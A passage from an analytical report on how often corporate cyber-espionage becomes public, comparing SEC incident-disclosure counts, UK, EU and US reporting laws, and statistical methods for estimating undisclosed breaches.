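Trackers disagree about how many companies have filed, partly because they count different things. The law firm Debevoise counts companies. Its *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024) found 11 that had filed under Item 1.05 by 28 March 2024, and its February 2025 review found 26. By contrast, Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, used software to collect every Item 1.05 report from the SEC's database. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, starts its count in April 2024. The latest Debevoise figures, from May 2026, come second-hand from ComplianceHub.Wiki, a regulatory compliance website.

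| Source | Period | Item 1.05 | Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debevoise | December 2023 to March 2024 | 11 companies | – |
| Debevoise | December 2023 to February 2025 | 26 companies | 34 companies (2024 only) |
| Greenberg Traurig | April 2024 to February 2025 | 15 companies | 26 companies |
| Block | To 12 November 2025 | 54 reports from 36 companies | – |
| Debevoise, via ComplianceHub.Wiki | December 2023 to May 2026 | 29 companies | 50 companies |

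The two law firms' counts agree for Item 1.05. Debevoise counted 26 filers, and subtracting the 11 early ones leaves 15, the same number Greenberg Traurig found. The counts differ for Item 8.01, under which Debevoise found 28 companies after 21 May 2024 alone. Item 8.01 covers every kind of event, so deciding which voluntary notices concern a cybersecurity incident takes some judgement.

Block's 54 is a count of reports, but the study treats each report as a separate incident, including three from UnitedHealth Group. Debevoise found that 13 of its 26 companies had filed amendments, so many of the repeat reports are probably updates on an incident already counted.

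Block found 36 companies by November 2025, but the later Debevoise tally has only 29. Amendments cannot explain the difference, and neither can the later date, since the number of companies that have ever filed cannot fall. Either the automated search included notices that Debevoise excludes, or one of the figures is wrong. The safest estimate is that between 30 and 40 companies used Item 1.05 in roughly its first two and a half years.

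All of these counts are small. The SEC had assumed 200 filings a year under Item 1.05 when it estimated the paperwork. It also cited data showing that public companies disclosed 188 breaches in 2021 through all channels. Most breaches at listed companies evidently become public by some other route or do not meet the materiality test.

The May 2024 statement seems to have moved notices from Item 1.05 to Item 8.01 without reducing their number. Before it, 17 companies had filed under Item 1.05 and six under Item 8.01, or about four and a half a month. From then to the end of 2024, nine filed under Item 1.05 and 28 under Item 8.01. Three companies used Item 8.01 first and Item 1.05 later, so 34 companies disclosed an incident for the first time, again about four and a half a month. The monthly rate under Item 1.05 alone fell by nearly two-thirds.

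### Filings about state spies

Debevoise also recorded what the 26 companies had disclosed under Item 1.05, either at first or in an amendment.

| Disclosed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Someone accessed or took data | 20 |
| The incident disrupted operations | 17 |
| The suspected attacker, by name or type | 6 |
| Possible involvement of a state, in the first notice | 3 |
| Possible involvement of a state, after amendments | 2 |

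The two were Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sells computing equipment and services to businesses. Both filed in January 2024 after losing emails to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. UnitedHealth at first suspected a state when hackers crippled its payments subsidiary that February, but the attackers turned out to be criminals.

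Microsoft detected its intrusion on Friday 12 January and filed its notice on 19 January, four business days later allowing for a public holiday. The spies had been reading the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff since late November. Hewlett Packard Enterprise filed about six weeks after learning of its intrusion. Neither company reported a material impact. After Gerding's statement, both notices could have been filed under Item 8.01.

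A third case followed on 15 October 2025, when F5, a maker of networking and security products, disclosed that hackers working for a state had held long-term access to its systems. They had taken some of the source code for its main product and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. F5 had learned of the intrusion on 9 August, more than two months before it told the public, and in September the US Justice Department approved a delay under Item 1.05's national security provision. By contrast, the FBI's private warning to Coca-Cola in 2009 did not lead to a public notice.

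F5's case shows that a company can treat stolen technology as serious enough to disclose under the rule. But F5's customers had to install software updates to protect themselves from whoever held the stolen information, and F5 could hardly have told thousands of them in confidence. Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise also supply technology to governments and large companies, which would want to know if a spy had been reading their supplier's email. A manufacturer whose design was stolen would have no comparable group to warn.

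Three companies are too few to establish a trend. If espionage notices arrive at random, a count of two in a year is consistent with an underlying average of anywhere from about 0.2 to seven a year, at 95% confidence. A year with none or five would not by itself show that companies had changed their behaviour.

### Salt Typhoon and the telecom companies

In 2024 investigators found that a Chinese state group known as Salt Typhoon had entered the networks of several American telecom companies. The group collected call records and, for a small number of prominent people, the communications themselves. By the end of December the White House had counted nine affected US companies. It was one of the most serious known cases of espionage against American business, and several of the victims were large listed companies.

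None of the 26 companies in Debevoise's review named Salt Typhoon in a notice under Item 1.05, and the only state group any of them named was Midnight Blizzard. AT&T was one of the 26, but its July 2024 notice was about criminals stealing customer records. AT&T and Verizon acknowledged Salt Typhoon's espionage in press statements in late December, months after newspapers had named them as victims, and said their networks were secure.

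The companies more likely stayed silent because they judged the espionage immaterial than because the Attorney General approved a delay. Their services kept working, the spies listened to only a few customers, and a customer who wanted to leave would have found that the main competitors had been breached too. A delay might explain a few months of silence, and AT&T had already received two for the criminal theft. But delays run out after 120 days unless the SEC grants more time, and a company that had judged the espionage to be material would then have had to file.

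The 2023 rule also added Item 106 to Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must disclose in their regular reports. Item 106 requires a company to state in its annual report whether cyber threats have materially affected its business or are reasonably likely to do so. A company that had judged the espionage immaterial for Item 1.05 could make the same judgment for Item 106, so investors could not rely on finding it in the annual report.

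The AT&T case shows the test's weakness especially clearly. The company filed a notice about the theft of records on nearly every customer, but not about an intrusion of great importance to national security. That reading of the rule is defensible because the rule was written for shareholders.

### Whether the rule raised the disclosure probability

The best evidence that the rule made a difference comes from Hewlett Packard Enterprise. In June 2023 the company learned of a theft of files, investigated, concluded that the theft was not material and made no announcement. In January 2024, with the rule in force, it announced a theft of emails, probably by the same group, even though it had again found no material impact. That notice also disclosed the earlier theft. The two cases are not fully comparable, because the theft of emails may have been more serious and Microsoft had published its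 own notice five days earlier.

Voluntary notices support the same view. ComplianceHub.Wiki suggests that companies file early under Item 8.01 so that they can't later be accused of delaying disclosure of a material incident. If so, the rule also prompts disclosures that it does not require. In August 2026, for example, the clothing company Levi Strauss used Item 8.01 to report that an intruder had used deception to get into three employees' computers and had taken corporate information. The company believed that no consumer data was affected, and its business was not interrupted. The notice gives no sign that a foreign state was involved, but a spy's theft might look much the same, and before the rule a company could easily have kept such an incident private.

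The totals have also risen. The SEC found 35 Form 8-K filings that reported material incidents in 2022, and 57 companies filed under one item or the other in roughly the first year of the rule. Companies also disclose faster. The median time from discovering a breach to disclosing it was 56 days in 2021, compared with 4.5 business days for notices under Item 1.05.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the rule. Attacks may have become more common between 2022 and 2024, and the SEC counted filings while Debevoise counted companies. The figures on speed compare all kinds of breaches with a selected group, in which about two-thirds of companies reported that their operations were disrupted. An outage attracts attention within hours, so many of those companies might have disclosed quickly even without the rule.

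The rule may produce few disclosures of espionage because it requires companies to report only material incidents. Managers who prefer silence judge materiality themselves, using facts that outsiders cannot see, and the loss from stolen research is hard to value. One commenter on the SEC's draft cited a 2022 study that found less than 1% of breaches to be material. Thefts of research might be material more often than the average breach, but the figure suggests that a rule of this kind can cover few incidents.

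In the invented example from earlier, investigators recognise 60 compromises as espionage, and six become public without any rule. Suppose 40 of the 60 victims are listed companies, and they judge one theft in ten to be material. The rule then requires them to disclose four cases. If one of the four would have become public anyway, the public count rises from six to nine and the multiplier falls from 33 to 22. That is an improvement, but 51 of the 60 recognised cases stay secret.

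Weak penalties further reduce the rule's effect. A company that files late can still use a simplified form for selling new securities, and it has limited protection from fraud claims over its failure to file on time. The SEC has punished companies for misleading investors about earlier incidents. They include the bank Flagstar, which paid $3.5 million, and four victims of the SolarWinds campaign. But according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, by May 2026 the SEC had not brought a case over a late or inadequate notice under Item 1.05. So far, the rule has added little to *C* in the earlier comparison, the loss a company faces if it keeps quiet and is exposed.

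The price of disclosing, *D*, seems to depend on the size of the company. Block measured share prices from the day before each report under Item 1.05 to five trading days after it, and found an average fall of 3.07%. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49%, while shares in larger ones rose 0.43%, a change that could easily be chance. Block did not adjust for movements in the wider market and counted some companies two or three times. If the pattern is real, large companies risk little by disclosing, but small ones have a strong motive to decide that an incident is immaterial.

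Neither Block's study nor the law firms' tallies compare similar victims before and after the rule. A convincing test would use espionage victims known from other sources, such as indictments or a security firm's records. It would compare the change in disclosure among listed companies with the change among private ones, which the rule does not cover. With just three espionage notices, such a test would detect only a very large effect.

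The rule has probably made companies, mainly large technology suppliers, slightly more likely to disclose espionage. Much of that increase depends on companies choosing to disclose more than the rule requires.

### Petitions to repeal the rule

Banks have led the opposition to the rule. On 22 May 2025, five associations of banks and securities firms asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 and the matching requirement for foreign companies. SIFMA, one of the five, argues in *SEC Cyber Disclosure Rule Endangers Victims and Fails to Advance Investor Protections* (2025) that the rule exposes victims to greater risk and adds cost and complexity. According to DLA Piper's *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2025), the petition echoed earlier criticism by Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, two SEC commissioners who had voted against the rule in 2023.

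Disclosure can be risky in espionage cases because a public notice can tell spies that their victim has found them, perhaps before investigators have traced every way in. When the SEC adopted the rule, it accepted some of this risk because it thought investors needed timely information. The Attorney General's power to delay disclosure is meant for such cases, but it depends on a busy official reaching a decision within days. A company that doubts it will get a delay has another reason to find the incident immaterial.

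A wider review of disclosure rules gave the critics another chance to object. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Paul Atkins (2026), who became SEC chair in 2025, invited comments by 13 April 2026 on how to focus company reports on material information. The five associations replied on 10 April. According to freewritings.law, they asked the SEC to repeal Items 106 and 1.05, or at least to narrow them and give companies more legal protection for statements about the future.

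The SEC has since proposed reducing required disclosures about executive pay (Law360, *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*), but it does not appear to have proposed any change to Item 1.05, which seems to remain in force in late 2026. Repealing Item 1.05 would remove the deadline but leave the older guidance on material incidents in place. Companies could still publish voluntary notices under Item 8.01, though fewer might do so without the fear of missing a deadline.

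## What other reporting laws capture and miss

A company that doesn't tell its shareholders about a theft may still have to report it to someone else. Some reporting laws are meant to protect customers from identity theft, and others to keep hospitals and water supplies running or to guard defence secrets. Each law has its own reporting trigger, the condition that obliges a victim to report.

Suppose a spy spends three months copying a company's unreleased product designs. Nothing stops working, and the spy takes no customer records. The table shows how the main rules outside securities law would treat this theft.

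| Rule | Reporting trigger | Would the theft set it off? | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | Loss of personal data | No | Customers and, in some states, the attorney general |
| UK network security rules | Interruption of an essential service | No | The sector's regulator |
| EU network security rules | Severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Possibly, in a covered sector | A national authority |
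| US defence contracts | Compromise of protected defence information | Only if the designs are defence information | The Department of Defense |
| US critical infrastructure act (not yet in force) | A substantial incident | Possibly, at a covered company | The federal cyber agency |
| UK bill (not yet law) | A significant incident, even without disruption | Possibly, at a covered company | The regulator and the national cyber agency |

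### Loss of personal data

In 2014 every US state except Alabama, New Mexico and South Dakota had a law requiring companies to tell customers about breaches of their personal data. The standard definition of personal data was a person's name combined with a Social Security number, a driving licence or state identity number, or a financial account number. Thirty states used a broader definition, which often added health records. Neither definition covered product designs, and the standard one also excluded the usernames and passwords of Allegheny's 7,000 employees, mentioned in the 2014 indictment.

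A spy might still trigger one of these laws by accident, for example by copying a payroll file along with the designs. The company would then have to tell its staff about the payroll file, but it would not need to mention the designs.

Bisogni and colleagues used the differences between state laws to estimate how many breaches stay out of public view. They took 1,502 breaches from the ITRC list for 2014 and 2015 and sorted them by state, year and sector. They assumed that organisations in the same sector were equally likely to suffer a breach wherever they were based. Any remaining difference between states could then reflect their laws. In simplified form, their model is

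expected public breaches = organisations × sector rate × effect of each legal provision

The table gives the estimated effect of each provision on the number of public breaches.

| Provision | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general receives notices and publishes them | +43% | +7% to +93% |
| Attorney general receives notices but does not publish them | +5% | −14% to +28% |
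| Companies must also notify credit agencies | +34% | +11% to +61% |
| "Risk of harm" exemption | −21% | −35% to −3% |
| Cap on penalties | −5% | −20% to +12% |
| Customers may sue over a missing notice | +13% | −6% to +35% |

The "risk of harm" exemption, which 39 states had, lets a company skip notification if it investigates and finds no reasonable likelihood of harm to customers. Like the SEC's materiality test, it lets the victim company decide whether it has to disclose.

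The model predicts 4.7 public breaches a year per 100,000 companies in the "retail and other business" sector in a state with none of these provisions. Publication by the attorney general and notices to credit agencies would together raise that to 9.0. Adding the exemption would then lower it to 7.2.

The study's model predicts that 1,264 breaches would have become public in 2015 if every state had required notices to credit agencies, published all notices and abolished the exemption. That is 62% more than the 781 on the list. Most of the increase comes from the wider notification and publication. The prediction falls to 1,005 if every state instead keeps the exemption.

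The result for publication is plausible, since an attorney general who posts letters online adds directly to the public record. The result for the exemption is less robust. As a check, Bisogni and colleagues left out finance and business, whose companies often operate in several states. The effect of publication fell to 28%, which could be due to chance, and the effect of the exemption disappeared. In a more complex version of the model, which fitted slightly worse, the exemption's effect appeared mainly in retail and other business, where it roughly halved the number of public breaches. Most corporate victims of espionage would belong to that sector, but its figures are uncertain because the list assigns each breach to the state of the company's headquarters, wherever the breach happened. Finance has the same problem and produced the model's largest outliers.

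That sector also had the fewest public breaches per organisation. Health organisations had about nine times as many, and educational institutions twelve times as many. Yet in the notification letters from four states, hacking caused 133 of the sector's breaches, compared with an expected 107. Bisogni and colleagues suspect that these businesses fail to notice many of their other breaches, but acknowledge that attackers may target them less.

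### From four states to the whole country

A much simpler calculation gives a larger hidden total. It starts from the four states that published notification letters in 2014 (California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont), with their 14% of US firms and about 40% of the breaches on the ITRC list. If the list had 100 breaches, 40 would come from the four states. If firms everywhere were equally visible, the national total would be

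40 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 286

That is about 2.9 times the number on the list. Applying this ratio to the 783 breaches that the ITRC recorded for 2014 gives roughly 2,240.

The calculation assumes that all 40 victims were based in the four states, but some may have been companies from elsewhere with customers there. If 20 were based elsewhere, only the other 20 would count toward the national estimate, which would be 20 ÷ 0.14, or 143. The multiplier would fall from 2.9 to 1.4.

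The mix of sectors also affects the count, because a state with many hospitals will have more public breaches than expected from its number of firms. The regression adjusts for this and gives a multiplier of 1.6 (1,264 ÷ 781). Neither figure covers breaches that nobody detected or that companies illegally concealed. Both figures also reflect the laws of a decade ago. They can't be applied to espionage because they are based on breaches of personal data.

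States that published breach notices had the smallest median breaches on the list. In states where neither the attorney general nor the credit agencies received notices, the median breach affected 2,929 records. The median was 6,000 where the attorney general received notices but did not publish them and credit agencies received none. Bisogni and colleagues infer that, without official publication, the press hears of breaches mainly from customers, so breaches affecting more people are more likely to become known. A theft of designs produces no letters to customers, so the press is unlikely to hear of it this way.

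The EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, also concerns personal data. Companies must report a breach to a national authority within 72 hours and tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Bisogni and colleagues, writing when the national authorities did not publish these reports, expected the confidentiality to encourage companies to report even doubtful cases, since doing so would hardly damage their reputation. Dutch organisations alone had reported 2,300 breaches in the first quarter of 2017, more than the model's estimate for the whole United States in a year.

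### Interruption of an essential service

The UK's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018, which derive from an EU directive, apply to energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital services. In the parliamentary debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the government said their purpose was to keep the lights on and the taps running. An operator must report an incident that has "a significant impact on the continuity" of its service.

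Regulators turn that phrase into thresholds. For health services in England, one threshold is more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm. For digital services, it can be 750,000 lost user-hours, a loss of confidentiality affecting more than 15,000 UK users, or damage of more than £850,000 to a single user. The digital thresholds could therefore cover some thefts. A cloud provider might have to report a spy's theft of one customer's research, but only if someone could value the damage at more than £850,000.

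Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British signals intelligence agency, receives summaries of the reports but is exempt from freedom of information law. Junade Ali and Chris Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute therefore sent 22 information requests to the regulators and other public bodies. Their study, *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, received funding from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. The requests produced the following figures for 2024.

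| Area | Reports | Cyber incidents | What officials said about the cyber incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, Scotland | 34 | 7 | Five reports of one supplier's breach, one infected website, one suspected attack on passwords |
| Northern Ireland, all sectors | 33 | 8 | None was a direct attack on the organisation |
| Transport, England and Wales | 11 | 3 | Refused to give the type |
| Water, England and Wales | 9 | 3 | Refused, citing national security |
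| Health, England | 6 | 5 | All ransomware |
| Digital service providers | 5 | 2 | Hackers exploited flaws in software |
| Digital infrastructure | 4 | 2 | Floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a service |
| Civil aviation | 1 | 0 | – |
| Energy; water in Scotland | 0 | 0 | – |
| Total | 103 | 30 | |

Most of the 103 reports concerned other failures, such as a power cut. The 30 cyber reports cover fewer than 30 incidents, because five Scottish health boards reported the same supplier's breach.

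Officials gave some detail about 16 of the 30 and described none of them as espionage. Three of the 16 could conceivably have been espionage, namely the two involving software flaws and the suspected attack on passwords. The six cases in water and transport whose type officials refused to disclose might also have been espionage. The water regulator held another five cyber reports that fell below the threshold for a NIS incident.

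### Thirty reports and 89 serious incidents

The NCSC counted 89 "highly significant and significant" incidents in its 2024 reporting year. Ali and Hicks subtract the 30 incidents reported under the NIS Regulations and conclude that the regulations may miss around two-thirds of such incidents (59 of 89, or 66%). This assumes that all 30 were among the NCSC's 89. If only 15 were, the regulations would have missed 83%.

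Ali and Hicks note that the NCSC's year ran from September 2023 to August 2024, while the reports covered the calendar year 2024, and that the NCSC and the regulators may classify incidents differently. They add that the NCSC deals with organisations the regulations do not cover and has sources other than compulsory reports. Many of its 89 incidents may therefore not have been reportable under the regulations, so the gap does not measure how often companies break the law.

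The study also suggests the true gap is probably larger, because the NCSC's count rose to 204 the following year. That inference is weak without the number of NIS reports for the same period, which may also have risen.

The types of attack differ even more than the totals. All five cyber incidents that met the health threshold in England were ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Ali and Hicks examined the technical warnings that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in 2024, some of them with allied agencies. Of the fourteen that described real attacks, five concerned espionage, five ransomware and four something else.

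The trigger probably explains part of the difference, because ransomware stops hospitals from treating patients and a spy reading files does not. But agencies choose which attacks to write about, and one warning may describe years of activity against many victims. The sample is also only five incidents. Even if 36% of reportable attacks were espionage, as in the warnings, there would be about an 11% chance of finding none among five.

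Ali and Hicks also cite a chart in the NCSC's 2025 review indicating that ransomware made up only about 10% of significant and highly significant incidents. The other 90% were not necessarily espionage, but the low ransomware share suggests that compulsory health reports poorly represent the serious attacks the NCSC handles.

EU figures are less detailed. The official summary for 2024, which Ali and Hicks cite, attributes 51% of incidents under the original directive to system failures and 37% to malicious acts, but doesn't break them down by type of attack. The NIS2 Directive, which replaced the original, applies to a wider range of incidents. Covered organisations must report those that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to themselves, or considerable damage to others. A theft of research could meet that test, but a company that can't value its loss could again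 argue that it wasn't severe.

### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain is also close to adopting a wider reporting trigger. The current regulations define an incident as an event with an actual adverse effect on the security of a system. A proposed bill would extend this to events "capable of having" such an effect, which Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes as a lower threshold. Organisations would have to report significant incidents affecting the security of their systems even if no service had yet stopped, which could include data theft.

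The victim would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and a fuller one within 72 hours. Both would go to the regulator and the NCSC, so the NCSC would learn of cases at once instead of through an annual summary.

The bill would also cover data centres, critical suppliers and managed service providers, which run computer systems for other companies. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), data centres, digital services and managed service providers would have to identify and inform customers that an incident had probably harmed. If a spy reached a carmaker's designs through its service provider, the provider would have to tell the carmaker. That could raise the detection probability, but the carmaker would not have to tell the public. If the spy broke into the carmaker's own network instead,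 the carmaker would have to report it under the bill only if it was itself a covered organisation.

The government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025. It completed its first passage through the House of Commons on 16 June 2026 and reached committee stage in the House of Lords in September (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025). By then the government had widened the data that companies must consider when deciding whether to report (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026). In October it tabled an amendment on AI security incidents, which would require further regulations and consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

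The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December 2026. The 2018 trigger still applies until the bill becomes law and the new duties take effect.

### Loss of defence information

DFARS 252.204-7012, a standard clause in US defence contracts, comes closest to a reporting requirement designed for espionage. It requires contractors to report a cyber incident affecting protected defence information to the Department of Defense within 72 hours of discovering it. The clause's definition of a compromise includes unauthorised copying of information, so an incident can be reportable even if it damages no systems.

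The duty to report depends on the government's interest in the information. If a spy copies drawings of a fighter's engine and plans for a new airliner from the same manufacturer, the drawings would normally trigger a report, but the plans alone would not, even if they were worth more to the company. A business that handles no protected defence information has nothing to report under the clause.

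A similar duty will soon apply to many civilian contractors. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, reported in October that the government had nearly finished rules for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. The rules will also require reports within 72 hours. These duties should help officials find espionage against government suppliers, but they do not require contractors to tell the public.

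### A substantial incident at a critical company

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would reach much further into private business. It concerns companies in 16 sectors, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure*, although CISA's final rule will determine which of them must report. Those that must will have 72 hours to report a substantial incident after they reasonably believe it occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

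A quiet theft could count as substantial, because the act lists a serious loss of confidentiality as an effect that can qualify. The company must still decide how serious the loss was. If it finds signs of an intruder but cannot tell which files left the network, it might reasonably believe the incident was minor.

The duty does not yet exist because CISA has not issued a final rule. President Biden signed the act on 15 March 2022, and CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final one. The agency held public meetings in June 2026, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) described them as a sign that the rule might change. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported that by July CISA was aiming to finish in September.

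The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Many commenters had asked CISA to narrow the rule's scope and reduce its burden, so the final version may cover fewer companies than the proposal. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, and companies may report voluntarily.

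CISA also introduced a more detailed reporting form in November 2026, asking victims to describe the intruder's methods in the terms of ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. CISA hopes this will help it connect incidents that would otherwise look unrelated. If it does, investigators could recognise a larger share of detected intrusions as espionage, even if victims report no more incidents than before.

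### Confidential reports and published totals

Most of these laws create confidential reports, which may add little to the public count. Under the state laws, notifying an attorney general who did not publish the notices had no clear effect on the number of known breaches. Officials could therefore learn much more from the new British and American duties while the public count stays almost unchanged.

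The public usually gets annual totals. The NCSC handled 430 incidents in its 2024 reporting year and 429 in the next. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that nationally significant incidents rose from 89 to 204 over the same period. The total did not grow, so either the severity of incidents or the NCSC's judgement of it must have changed. The NCSC also counted 347 incidents of data theft in the 2024 reporting year, but Ali and Hicks found no breakdown by type of attack that would separate espionage from extortion.

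More detail may be hard to obtain. Ali and Hicks had to negotiate with several authorities, and Northern Ireland's finance department at first refused to release even totals. In the United States, companies that report voluntarily can ask CISA to protect their information from disclosure. Governments have good reason to hide victims' names, especially when a small sector has only one or two incidents. Ali and Hicks propose combining the reports in a single national source, which could publish breakdowns without exposing individual victims. If those breakdowns included the number of intrusions that officials attribute to foreign states, researchers could compare that number with the number of public cases and estimate how many of the intrusions known to officials remain secret.

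## Multiplying the public count by an estimated disclosure rate

As long as officials keep such breakdowns to themselves, researchers must find the rate of disclosure elsewhere. They usually measure it in a group of victims whose cases are already known, then apply it to everyone. The estimator is

estimated total = public count ÷ estimated revelation probability

This calculation rearranges the earlier product of stages, so any error comes from the probability. Nobody can measure that probability directly in the group of interest, because finding the share of espionage compromises that became public requires knowing the total. The estimate therefore assumes that a rate measured in one group holds in another.

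A disclosure rate may not hold even for similar companies a few months apart. In early 2013 The New York Times, Twitter, Facebook and Apple announced within weeks of each other that hackers had attacked them. In NDTV's *Yes, we were hacked, admit tech giants all in a row* (2013), Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called this a "hide in the noise" effect, because an admission attracts less attention when others are making them too. A disclosure rate measured in 2012 would have been too low for those weeks, and using it would have made a rise in disclosure look like a rise in hacking.

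### Insurance claims as the complete record

A company that hides an incident from the public may still report it to its insurer to claim the money. Sangari, Dallal and Whitman (2022), in *Modeling Under-Reporting in Cyber Incidents*, therefore treated insurance claims as a complete record and compared the public record with them. Their first dataset held more than 30,000 US cyber insurance policies from several insurers, with any claims made on them. The second held more than 100,000 publicly reported US incidents from several decades, gathered from news sites, SEC filings and other sources. They took the number of firms of each size from a database of companies.

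For companies with a given revenue, the method is

under-reporting factor = rate of claims among insured companies ÷ rate of public incidents among all companies

Suppose insured companies of a certain size make two claims a year per 100 policies, while the public record shows one incident a year per 1,000 companies of that size. The factor for multiplying the public count is then 20.

Most individual policies have no claims, so the raw rates are noisy. Sangari and colleagues averaged them over companies with similar revenue, fitted a smooth curve to each dataset and divided one curve by the other. The resulting factor was above 100 for the smallest companies and close to one for the largest. They multiplied the public incidents at each level of revenue by this factor, added the results and estimated that public databases contain about 3% of all incidents.

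The estimated factor is less reliable for the smallest and largest companies. The company database lists far more firms with under 15 employees than the US census does, which lowers the apparent rate of public incidents among them and may exaggerate their factor. For companies with revenue above $100 million, the factor fell below one in a third of the data set aside for testing. Taken literally, this would mean that more incidents became public than occurred. Sangari and colleagues consider it a statistical anomaly, because there were few large companies and the margins of error were wide. Large companies may also pay for smaller incidents themselves, in which case the claims would not include every incident.

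### Why 33 is the wrong multiplier for a large company

A rate of 3% implies a multiplier of 33, which matches the earlier invented example only by coincidence. Applying that multiplier to other lists of public incidents can produce wrong estimates. The following invented figures show how, using a multiplier of 100 for small companies and one for large companies.

| | Small companies | Large companies | All |
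|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10,000 | 200 | 10,200 |
| Public incidents | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Revelation probability | 1% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Public incidents × 34 | 3,400 | 6,800 | 10,200 |

As in the earlier example of large and small companies, the overall multiplier gives the right total but the wrong split. It yields 6,800 incidents at large companies, which had only 200. The total is right only because the list has the same mix of companies as the data that produced the multiplier. Public lists of espionage victims contain mostly large companies, so multiplying their counts by 33 applies a figure that comes mainly from small businesses.

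Averaging the two groups' rates gives a worse estimate. The simple average of 1% and 100% is 50.5%, which implies a multiplier of about two and a total of 594. The safe procedure is to divide each group's public count by that group's rate and add the results, as Sangari and colleagues did for revenue.

The study also found that, after allowing for revenue, ransomware was more under-reported than hacking that exposed data, probably because laws more often require companies to report exposed data. Those laws seldom cover theft of trade secrets either, so the factor for hacking is probably too low for espionage. Wholesalers had a factor of 4.2, while retailers and manufacturers had factors below one. Retailers hold a lot of consumer data and so must report more often, but that doesn't apply to manufacturers, and the study doesn't explain their low factor.

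The data were too thin to examine every combination of size, industry and type of incident, so the study assumed that each characteristic has the same proportional effect regardless of the others. The retail results suggest that this assumption may not hold. A factor for hacking at large manufacturers, for example, would therefore be a guess built from separate estimates for size, industry and type of incident.

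### Thefts that never reach an insurer

Insurance claims data can be complete only for incidents that a company noticed and that caused losses it could claim for. Many espionage cases don't meet both conditions. The company may not know about the theft. If it does know and the theft damaged nothing, it may have little to claim beyond the cost of investigators, and the insurer could then record the case as ordinary hacking.

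Suppose spies compromise 100 large companies, and ten of the thefts lead to insurance claims and ten become public. Dividing claims by public cases gives a factor of one, but the true factor is ten. The factor near one for large companies is therefore weak evidence that their espionage cases become public, because insurers and the public may be missing the same thefts.

Late reporting is another problem, and *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) notes that the delays differ between industries. Unless last year's count is first adjusted for late cases, applying a rate estimated from older incidents will give too low a total. Sangari and colleagues expected under-reporting to change slowly because it depends mainly on the law, but the SEC adopted its incident rule less than a year after their study appeared.

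### Following the victims of one campaign

A victim cohort avoids the insurers altogether. It is a set of victims of one campaign known from a source other than their own disclosures, such as an indictment or a journalist's investigation. The estimate is

disclosure rate = victims that named themselves ÷ victims that the spies compromised

Every case is espionage, which is a great advantage, but counting is difficult. The table gives the best available figures for four campaigns. It excludes Google, which revealed the first campaign in a statement.

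| Campaign | Victims | Named themselves | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's attackers, 2009–10 | 20 to 33 companies, not all shown to be compromised | 2 to 4 | 6% to 20% |
| Cloud Hopper, from about 2014 | At least 25 companies | 1 or 2 | 8% at most |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About 100 companies | No complete count | Unknown |
| Campaign reported by Anthropic, 2025 | A small number of about 30 targets | No complete count | Unknown |

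### Google and the other victims of 2009–10

In January 2010 Google said that at least twenty other large companies had been "similarly targeted". Two months later Google (2010) referred to more than twenty other US companies as "victims". Neither statement shows how many of them the hackers got into. *Google China cyberattack part of vast espionage campaign, experts say* cited congressional and industry sources who put the number of companies attacked at 34 or more, or at least 33 others if that count included Google.

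Accounts of who came forward also differ. NDTV's article mentions only Intel and Adobe, and describes both as reluctant. iTnews' *HBGary emails out Morgan Stanley as Aurora victim* lists Adobe, Juniper Networks and the web host Rackspace. Together the lists name four companies, so the share that named themselves could be as low as two in 33 or as high as four in 20. Citizen Lab's *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* reports that even Adobe said at first that it did not know whether the attack on it was linked to the one on Google.

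Few of these disclosures were clearly unprompted. Adobe went public on the same day as Google, and Rackspace followed within days. Claburn (2010), in *Other Targets In Google Cyber Attack Surface*, mentions a report that Google had asked the other 33 companies to come forward, though Google's spokesperson said it had given them only technical information. The ratio has to exclude Google because the public learned of the campaign from its announcement. A cohort discovered through a victim's announcement always includes at least one company that disclosed, even if almost no victims disclose.

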